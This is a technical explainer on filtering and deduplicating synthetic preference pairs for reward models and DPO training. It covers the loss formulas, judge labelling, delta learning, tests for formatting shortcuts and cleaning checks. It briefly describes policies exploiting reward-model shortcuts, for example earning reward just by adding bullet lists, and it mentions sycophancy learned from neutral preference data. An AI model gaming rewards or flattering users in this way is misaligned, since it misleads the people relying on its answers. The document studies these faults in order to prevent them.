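# Filtering and Deduplicating Synthetic Preference Pairs for Reward Models and Preference Tuning

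## What is trained on synthetic preference pairs, and where the pairs go wrong

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which does not by itself make it a good assistant, so developers train it further before release. One common stage of this training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" as the better response and the other labeled "rejected". In early systems, human annotators supplied the labels. Now AI models often write both responses, and the label comes from an AI judge or from how the pair was constructed. These synthetic preference pairs cost far less than human comparisons but have defects of their own.

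Developers use these pairs to train a reward model or to tune a language model directly. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers then tune the policy, the language model whose behaviour they want to change, so that its responses score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which tunes the policy on the pairs without a reward model. Both methods train the model toward whatever the labels favour, even when the labels are wrong, so developers clean the pairs first.

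### From a prompt to a labelled pair

Suppose the prompt is "Which planet has the shortest day?" One generator (a model that writes candidate responses) answers, "Jupiter. It turns once in just under ten hours." Another answers, "Mercury, because it moves fastest around the Sun." Both responses go to a judge, here a language model told to pick the better one.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) numbered the two responses and recorded the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token. Because judges tend to favour one position, Lee and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives the Jupiter answer 0.90 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, the average is 0.80. Jupiter wins, and the training set gains one row containing the prompt, the Jupiter answer as chosen and the Mercury answer as rejected.

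The row can also store the 0.80. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on such soft labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that soft labels gave much better results than labels recording only the winner, at least when the judge answered without first writing out its reasoning. Some public datasets store only the winner, so a 0.51 verdict can't be distinguished from a 0.99 one.

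### The two losses

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The standard one for reward models takes its name from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The reward model has adjustable parameters $\phi$ and gives a response the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's probability that the chosen response is better. Logarithms are natural. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

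If the reward model scores the Jupiter answer at 1.2 and the Mercury answer at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690, or about 0.371. If the judge had wrongly preferred the Mercury answer, the same scores would give a difference of −0.8, a sigmoid of 0.310 and a loss of 1.171. The gradient on each score has size one minus the sigmoid, so it would rise from 0.310 to 0.690. Because the wrong label contradicts the model's current scores, its gradient here is more than twice as large as the correct label's.

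The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so scores on different prompts have no common zero. The loss is old but still in everyday use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained eight reward models with this loss alone, and *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it for the first stage of training.

DPO gets from here to the policy by a change of variables. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. Rafailov and colleagues took the known solution to that problem and rearranged it to give the reward:

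$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is very expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one takes the difference between two responses. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

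$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

with $\theta$ for the policy's own parameters. Take $\beta$ = 0.1. If tuning has raised the log-probability of the Jupiter answer by 4 and lowered that of the Mercury answer by 4, the bracket holds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.371 again. Before the first update the policy equals the reference, the bracket holds 0, and every pair in the set, good or bad, has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Each update then makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely, and it weights most heavily the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

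### Where the label comes from

In the planet example, the judge compared the two responses side by side. Its verdict directly gives the preference that the loss uses, but it can depend on the order in which the responses are shown, and it applies only to that pair.

A judge can instead score each response, and a script then builds pairs from the scores. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scheme. For each prompt, it collected responses from four models drawn from a pool and averaged the four ratings of each response. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from those with lower averages. If the averages are 4.50, 4.25, 3.00 and 2.75, there is a one-in-three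 chance that the 4.25 response is picked, which gives a score gap (chosen minus rejected) of only 0.25. Scores can also tie, which leaves no winner.

A judge can score each response separately while seeing several at once. Cui and colleagues put all four responses into a single prompt so that the judge would hold them to one standard. In one test set, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, a reward model trained on these ratings agreed with human labels on 65.2% of pairs, compared with 62.0% for a version trained on one overall score from separate prompts. Because the versions differ in both the scores and the prompts, the result does not show which difference helped. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) combines scoring with comparison. Three judges score each candidate, the median scores determine the pairs, and a separate judge then compares the two candidates in each pair. The paper keeps only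 pairs where both methods give the same winner.

The last route needs no judge, because each pair is built with a known winner. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) did this in *TOUMAII* for tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to outside software. The chosen response is a reference call from an existing, quality-filtered dataset, and the rejected one is a small model's call in the same situation, if it differs from the reference. This takes few resources, and it gave them about 4.5 million pairs. However, a call that differs from the reference is not necessarily worse. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some rejected calls may be valid alternatives and that some references may contain errors.

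### Where the practice came from

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed a language model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked, as a multiple-choice question, which one better fitted a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model.

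That left open whether AI labels could replace human ones. In 2023 Lee and colleagues, at Google, trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, then tuned a policy against each. On summarisation, human evaluators compared both policies with a model fine-tuned only on example summaries. They preferred the AI-feedback policy to that baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. The two policies tied when compared with each other. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. UltraFeedback, from the same year, provided a large open training set of 340,025 pairs, built from 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 models.

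*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that an AI system does. It remains unknown how far the two probabilities differ and how the difference affects the models trained downstream.

### Six kinds of fault

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The Mercury answer carries the label chosen. |
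| Broken or empty response | The rejected response is blank, or stops in the middle of a word. |
| Two responses that hardly differ | "Jupiter." against "It's Jupiter." |
| Repeated prompt | The planet question appears six times, once for each pairing of four responses. |
| Lopsided mix of tasks | Half the prompts ask for information and almost none ask for help with a plan. |
| Shortcut feature | The chosen response is nearly always the longer one, so length alone predicts the label. |

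Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on the detector. For UltraFeedback, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 6% of items with an automatic error finder. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that an independent reward model disagreed with the label on 20% to 30% of the pairs checked. The reward model can also be wrong, so disagreement doesn't prove that a label is an error.

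Blank and identical responses are the clearest cases of a degenerate pair, one that carries no usable comparison. Degenerate pairs can be very common. Of the 9.65 million candidate pairs that Pötzsch and colleagues generated, 2.8 million had a "rejected" call that their scoring could not distinguish from the reference, usually because the small model had got it right. Similar wording does not reliably show that a pair is degenerate. In one of their pairs, the only difference is that the chosen call asks for a price in "usd" and the rejected call in "USD". These mean the same thing to a reader, but case-sensitive software would reject the second. Two responses can also share almost no wording and be equally good. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better generators to improve a preference dataset brought no gain, probably because the responses were all too good to show a meaningful contrast.

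Repetition and imbalance are faults of the whole set, so inspecting a single pair won't reveal them. Lambert and colleagues built three versions of UltraFeedback from the same roughly 64,000 prompts, with 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. DPO on the largest version gave about the same average performance as DPO on the smallest. Djuhera and colleagues found that requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up between 2% and 6% of the datasets they examined.

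Shortcut features such as length are harder to judge as errors, because the extra length sometimes makes an answer better. In the GPT-judged pairs used for Olmo 3, a fifth of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones by about 538 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more.

### The same fault in a reward model and in a DPO policy

Some faults affect reward models and preference tuning in the same way. If the two responses in a pair are identical, the bracketed term in either loss is always exactly zero. The two halves of the update cancel, so the pair uses computing time without changing the model.

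Labelling errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the reward difference that DPO would ideally learn between two responses as log(q/(1−q)), where q is the probability that the label in the data favours a given response. The same formula gives the score difference in a Bradley-Terry reward model. If correct labelling would favour a response 90% of the time, the ideal difference is log 9, or about 2.20. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, q falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the difference to 1.05, which is about half as large but still favours the right response. But if the judge gets 70% of labels wrong whenever the better answer is the shorter one, q for those pairs is 0.34 and the difference is −0.66, so the model learns to prefer the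 worse answer.

Wrong labels affect reward models and DPO differently. A reward model scores responses that nobody has labelled, and the policy is then trained to produce whatever scores well. Pan and colleagues argue that reward models memorise wrong labels and that optimising the policy against their scores amplifies the error. DPO has no such step, so a wrong label directly changes the probability of particular texts, and developers have no separate reward model to test and repair before the policy changes.

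A pair with a blank rejected response is easy for a reward model to learn but perhaps still useful, since a blank reply should score low if the policy ever produces one. A DPO policy can reduce its loss on the same pair just by lowering the probability of a blank reply, which was already low. Once the loss is small, the pair has little weight in the gradient, and the policy has learned little from the good response.

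These contrasts come from the formulas, not from an experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same faulty pairs. Published tests of cleaning mostly use DPO. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods, and its main results come from tuning Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, with DPO. Djuhera and colleagues also used DPO. These tests don't show whether a filter that helps with DPO also produces a better reward model.

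### The usual order of operations

Yeh and Li define cleaning as a problem of mixture. A share α of the pairs comes from a low-quality source and the rest from a high-quality one, and the task is to remove or correct the α part. They split the work into identifying a bad pair and then treating it, by deletion or by reversing the label. The definition suits faults inside a pair. Repetition and imbalance need steps of their own, and a full pipeline usually runs roughly like this:

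1. Choose the prompts and the models that will write the responses.
2. Generate the responses and label the pairs.
3. Remove broken, tied and near-identical pairs.
4. Remove duplicates (deduplication) and anything that overlaps with evaluation data (decontamination).
5. Judge the remaining pairs again, and keep those on which the judgments agree.
6. Drop, flip or relabel the suspect ones.
7. Select by score gap or difficulty.
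8. Balance prompts, tasks and response length.
9. Train, and compare the result with a model trained on the unfiltered pairs.

The steps are ordered largely by how much compute they take. Comparing two strings takes almost none, so it makes sense to remove pairs with identical responses before calling a judge on the rest. Balancing comes late because every filter changes the mix of pairs. For example, if an agreement filter keeps 90% of 1,000 coding pairs and 60% of 1,000 chat pairs, 900 coding pairs and 600 chat pairs remain.

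Practice varies. Cui and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with test data before generating any responses. Wang and colleagues started from two finished datasets, of 77,016 and 40,476 raw pairs, and did steps 3 and 4 together. They pooled the pairs and removed ties, empty or invalid responses, identical responses, duplicates, duplicates with contradictory labels, and overlaps with benchmarks. This left 96,855 pairs, a 17.6% reduction before any check of whether the remaining labels were correct.

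## Choosing the models that write the two responses

The choice of generators limits what filtering can achieve, because a filter can only select from the pairs they produce. If both responses in a pair are equally good, no judge can make the pair a useful comparison. If one generator uses bullet lists far more often than the other, most pairs in the set may share a formatting difference that a reward model can learn as a shortcut.

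Developers mostly generate the two responses in one of three ways. They can draw responses from a large pool of models and have a judge pick the winner, as UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 did. They can use one strong model and one weak model, and always label the strong model's response as chosen. Or they can have a model write one response and then ask for another that is deliberately better or worse.

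### One strong model and one weak one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argued for using a strong and a weak model without a judge. Their hypothesis is that a pair can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one in some useful way. The model learns from that difference, or delta.

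Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, can make a model worse even when DPO on the same responses improves it slightly. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that roughly matched or outperformed Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Training the larger Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, each paired with its rejected partner, raised the average to 64.5.

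In their main test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B before preference tuning and used the 271,000 prompts from the original recipe. That recipe had used models of around 70 billion parameters to write responses and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judging. In the new test, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Tuning on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data.

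Always labelling the larger model's answer as preferred introduces noise, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched these size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement.

The size of the quality gap between the two responses mattered more. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average score gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72B model with the 32B and with the 14B, made the tuned model worse. On these, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering both pushes the model away from good behaviour when both responses are much better than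 its own.

They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle to the ideal direction. Call the cosines of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. The student can improve if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle > 0$$

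Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction that is perpendicular to the ideal, and $e_\Delta$ is the perpendicular part of the difference between the teachers. With cosines of 0.6 for the student and 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers, the first term is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The second term measures how closely the teachers' errors align with the student's. It is usually close to zero in a space with many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers help.

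A preference pair can be useful even when both responses are correct or both are incorrect. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tuned an 8B model with DPO on mathematics pairs in all four combinations of correct and incorrect responses. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and even pairs of two wrong answers improved the model. Some of the benefit apparently comes from the quality of the reasoning.

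### Olmo 3's search for contrast

For Olmo 3, its family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI started with a pool of generators and a judge, replacing the older generators with better ones and upgrading the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. DPO on the new pairs gave an average of 55.4, against 55.5 with the preference data from the previous generation, OLMo 2. The developers attributed this failed upgrade, mentioned earlier, to a lack of contrast.

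They then made two changes to increase the contrast. First, they drew each prompt's four responses from a pool of more than 20 models but required exactly two to come from a list of seven smaller or older models. Random draws would have included at least two of these only about a third of the time. Second, they always used the response the judge scored lowest as the rejected one. For the four averages used earlier (4.50, 4.25, 3.00 and 2.75), choosing randomly among the three losers gives an expected score gap of 1.17, while always choosing the worst gives 1.75.

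Separately, *Olmo 3* builds pairs by the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. It compares the sources by tuning the same 7B development model on each. The average below covers nine benchmarks, four of which appear in the table: BBH (hard reasoning tasks), MATH (competition problems), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat responses compared by a judge).

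| Preference data | Average | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Better generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models in every draw | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
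| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both sources combined | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The two contrast changes added 2.0 points to the pool-and-judge design. The strong-over-weak pairs reached almost the same average without a judge, but did better on mathematics and worse on IFEval. Combining the sources gave the best result, though much of the gain came from BBH. Over the other eight benchmarks, the combination averaged 59.5, compared with 58.6 for the strong-over-weak pairs alone.

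Results from the reasoning version of Olmo 3 also support delta learning. More supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on the same kind of response, paired with one from Qwen3 0.6B, improved it.

The final preference set for the non-reasoning model has 259,922 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 41,724 | 16.1% |
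| Coding | 41,647 | 16.0% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13.5% |
| Chat | 30,741 | 11.8% |
| Mathematics | 27,089 | 10.4% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| UltraFeedback and DaringAnteater (general prompts) | 23,181 | 8.9% |
| Other tasks, including questions about tables | 17,338 | 6.7% |
| Conversations of several turns | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 2.5% |

In the multi-turn conversations, the two responses differ only in the last turn. Either the same two Qwen3 models wrote that turn, or GPT-4o wrote the preferred version and GPT-3.5 the rejected one. The developers also capped the difference in length within chat and multi-turn pairs.

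### Shortcuts from a fixed pair

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results for the strong-over-weak design. They started with a preference set built for OLMo 2 1B, with responses from many models and labels from a judge. They kept the prompts, regenerated every response with one pair of models, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They then tuned six open models with DPO on the original set and on the version generated by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

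For four of the six, they also tried four other generator pairs: Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B and 1B, OLMo 2 7B and 1B, and Gemma 2 27B and 9B. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Tuned model | Many generators and a judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Mean of the five pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
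| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

A mismatch between the prompts and the tuned models doesn't explain the difference. Curci and colleagues also tuned the supervised fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, the model for which the original set was made. Tuning on the original pairs raised its score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while tuning on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average.

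Their explanation is that the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response. Take any feature $f$ that a response either has or lacks, such as a bullet list, and guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one. If both or neither have it, toss a coin. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses with the feature and $p_r$ the share for the rejected generator. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

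$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, and the bracket covers ties. If the rejected generator uses the feature more, one simply reverses the guess, so in general

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet lists in 80% of its responses and the rejected generator in 30%. Of 1,000 pairs, 560 have bullets only in the chosen response, 60 only in the rejected one, 240 in both and 140 in neither. A rule could ignore the content and pick whichever response has bullets, choosing at random when both or neither do. It would be right on 560 pairs plus half of the 380 ties, or 75% of the total.

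Generating more pairs leaves the figure at 75%. Deleting pairs can lower it to 50%, but only by removing 500 of the 560 pairs in which only the chosen response has bullets. This would remove half the dataset to correct one feature, and correcting the next might require deleting more pairs.

A reward model can use the same shortcut. If it could detect only bullets, the Bradley-Terry loss would train it to score a response with bullets log(560/60), or about 2.23, higher than one without. A policy trained against that reward model would earn reward just by adding bullets.

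Averages over a whole dataset can hide style differences between the two generators. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullets in 90% of coding answers and 30% of chat answers, while the rejected generator uses them in 30% and 90%. With equal numbers of coding and chat prompts, guessing which response was chosen from bullets alone is 50% accurate overall. It is 80% accurate within each group if the guess favors bullets for coding and no bullets for chat. A model can distinguish coding prompts from chat prompts, so it can still learn both shortcuts.

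When responses come from a pool of models, the same model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences between models partly cancel. Curci and colleagues prove that the accuracy falls to 50% if the judge's choice is unrelated to the feature. Real judges often favour length and formatting, so that condition won't always hold. The chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the judged set, compared with 82% when Qwen3 4B was preferred over Qwen3 0.6B and 87% for the Gemma pair.

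Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias and still gave poor results. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair picked as an extreme example.

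The training records fit this account. Policies trained on the single-pair data learned to rank their training pairs more accurately than policies trained on the judged data, a difference of about 27%, yet their benchmark scores improved less. A clearer difference in quality would also be easier to learn, so the high training accuracy is only suggestive. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting features and retrain, which would have tested the cause directly.

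Geng and colleagues found that DPO can amplify a small difference in style far beyond anything in the training data. Before DPO, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1. When both responses in the training pairs had three headings, it wrote 6.1.

The last column of the table shows whether using more generators helps without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and labelled the higher-tier model's response as chosen. Three of the four tuned models did better than they did with the average single pair of generators. Even in the best case, this closed only about two-fifths of the gap to the judged data, and most of the improvement came from IFEval. Using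 more generators seems to help, but judging each response probably helps more.

### Running the feature test on one's own data

The test needs only the finished pairs. The derivation assumes that the two models write independently, but the result doesn't depend on this. In the bullet example, the accuracy follows from the difference between 560 and 60, which equals the difference between 800 and 300 whether or not the models write independently. The test therefore also works when one response is an edited copy of the other.

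1. Write a yes-or-no check for each surface feature. Those of Curci and colleagues include bullet lists, numbered lists, bold text, boxed formulas and a line beginning "answer:".
2. For each feature, count the share of chosen responses that have it and the share of rejected responses that have it. Halve the difference, ignore the sign and add 0.5.
3. Repeat the count within each kind of prompt and for each pair of generators.
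4. Train a logistic regression on all the features together, and measure its AUROC on prompts held out from training. Keep both responses to a prompt on the same side of the split.
5. Run the same checks on a judged, multi-generator set for comparison.

Small groups can give misleadingly high accuracy, because ignoring the sign means the result can never be below 50%. For example, if a feature is unrelated to the label and appears in exactly one of the two responses in half the pairs, its measured accuracy will usually be below about 52% with 1,000 pairs, but can reach 57% by chance with 100.

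A feature with a high figure may still be relevant to quality. Curci and colleagues argue that a marker the task requires would appear in both responses. But a weak model may ignore a requested format, and then the missing marker is a fault. Looking separately at prompts that ask for the feature and prompts that don't helps.

The test also finds only the features someone thought to list. A generator pair can pass on subtler habits. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to neutral preference data.

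### Why the same pair worked for Olmo 3

Both sets of experiments used pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, with very different results. These pairs raised the average of Olmo 3's 7B development model by 5.7 points, but in the tests by Curci and colleagues they changed the averages of five tuned models by between −0.14 and +0.67. Both groups used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the basic loss doesn't explain the difference.

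The difference in results more likely comes from which models were tuned. Olmo 3 used a 7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Geng and colleagues also succeeded with models at this stage, including OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 on their weak pairs and to 54.8 on the full OLMo 2 preference data. Curci and colleagues mostly tuned finished chat models, which may have had less left to gain. One exception, their OLMo 2 1B, had also only had supervised fine-tuning, but it is much smaller.

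Training settings may matter too. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often caused substantial damage with single-pair data, so they had to search much lower rates, but Olmo 3's final 7B run used 10⁻⁶ on its mixed data. The prompts and benchmarks also differ, and none of these papers varies the factors one at a time.

Olmo 3's best result came from mixing sources, which makes it easier to reconcile with the argument about shortcuts. If half of a dataset comes from the bullet-list pair above, and the other half from a judged pool in which 55% of both chosen and rejected responses have bullets, the shares with bullets become 67.5% for chosen responses and 42.5% for rejected ones. The accuracy of the bullet guess then falls from 75% to 62.5%. Olmo 3 instead attributes the gain to the two sources teaching different skills, and its results on separate benchmarks support that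 explanation as well. The mixed design looks like the safest choice for a new dataset. A single strong-over-weak pair is easy enough to try, but it should be tested against judged data on the model that will actually be tuned.

### Writing the second response to order

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets the preference label before generating the second response. A model writes a first response. It then receives that response, a list of qualities such as accuracy and coverage, and an instruction to write another response that is better or worse on some of them. In one example, the first response summarises a post about a broken-down car whose owners were waiting for their breakdown service when a police officer called a tow truck. The worse version leaves out the breakdown service, so the reason for the post's complaint is missing.

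Unlike the researchers in the DPO studies, Shen and colleagues trained reward models. They generated the pairs with PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, and tested four small reward models on three datasets. The table shows how often one of these reward models, Gemini Nano 1, picked the preferred response in held-out pairs from the original datasets.

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summarisation |
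|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.67% | 79.69% | 74.61% |
| AI-judged pairs only | 56.25% | 62.89% | 68.75% |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.33% | 74.61% | 71.48% |
| Original and AI-judged pairs | 61.33% | 76.17% | 73.83% |
| Original and RMBoost pairs | 67.97% | 90.23% | 77.34% |

Adding RMBoost pairs to the original data raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of reward model and dataset, while adding AI-judged pairs lowered it in all 12. RMBoost pairs on their own never matched the original data, so they work better as a supplement than as a replacement.

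RMBoost has a smaller advantage over other methods that produce pairs with a known winner. An earlier method, RLCD, generates the two responses separately, one from a prompt asking for a good answer and one from a prompt asking for a bad one. When trained on synthetic pairs alone, RMBoost's reward models beat RLCD's in seven of the 12 cases, lost in four and tied in one. RMBoost also used about 30% more tokens.

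Much of the gain seems to come from the list of qualities. Without it, accuracy on question answering with the mixed data fell from 67.97% to 63.67%, the same as with the original pairs alone. Skipping a final quality check by an AI judge lowered accuracy only to 67.41%, so careful instructions to the generator helped more here than filtering afterwards.

Deliberate edits can also create shortcuts. ByteDance's technical report on Seed1.5-VL (2025), a model that handles images and text, warns that reward models learn the traces of such edits. Suppose a trace appears in 90% of edited responses and 10% of unedited ones. If every edit makes the response worse, a reward model can identify the preferred response with 90% accuracy from the trace alone. If half the edits improve the response and half worsen it, the trace is equally common in preferred and rejected responses, and the accuracy drops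 to 50%. RMBoost can edit in both directions, which offers some protection, although improving and worsening a text may leave different traces.

Shen and colleagues also tried a version that needs less generation, because it takes an existing good response as chosen and writes only a worse one. It beat the standard method on two of the three datasets. The test pairs were not made by editing, so recognising edits could not have raised those scores. But this version puts every edit in the rejected response, where a trace of editing would best predict the label, so it most needs the feature test before training.

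## Removing broken, tied and near-identical pairs

Once each pair has a label, the first cleaning step is to remove broken, tied and near-identical pairs. The table lists eight checks for finding them, ordered roughly from least to most compute.

| Check | How to detect it | What happens if the pair stays |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or empty text | A missing value, or nothing left after removing spaces | The model learns to tell text from no text |
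| Truncation | The generator stopped at its length limit, or a code block never closes | A cut-off chosen response trains the policy to stop mid-sentence |
| Repetition loop | The response hit the limit and the same word sequences recur | A looping chosen response makes loops more likely |
| Wrong language | A language identifier disagrees with the language the prompt calls for | Language can predict the label in place of quality |
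| Identical responses | The two strings match after normalization | The pair uses compute and changes nothing |
| Tie | Equal scores, or a verdict of "equal quality" | The label records an arbitrary choice |
| Two refusals | A list of stock phrases, then a classifier or judge | Under DPO, refusals can become rarer |
| Two bad responses | Both scores fall below a floor, or both answers fail a test | The model learns to rank failures, which may say little about good answers |

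### The rules in practice

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed any pair in which the content of either response was None, Python's marker for a missing value. A filter like this should check for the missing value rather than the word "None", which is a correct answer to "How many moons does Venus have?"

For Multi-Head ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues normalized the text in three steps before checking whether two responses were identical. NFKC, a Unicode standard, replaces variant characters with a common form, case folding removes differences in capitalization, and whitespace collapsing turns any run of spaces or line breaks into one space. After this, "Jupiter." and "JUPITER." match. They used the normalized text only for comparisons and trained on the original.

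Each step can erase a difference that matters. NFKC turns "10²" into "102", so a right answer and a wrong one become the same string. Collapsing whitespace removes the indentation that determines whether a Python program runs, and case folding would merge the "usd" and "USD" tool calls described earlier. Comparing the raw strings is safer for code, mathematics and tool calls.

Truncation can also happen during training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) capped the prompt and response together at 1,024 tokens, and caps like this are common. If two long responses first differ after the cap, the model receives two identical texts. The identity check should therefore run again on the token sequences used in training.

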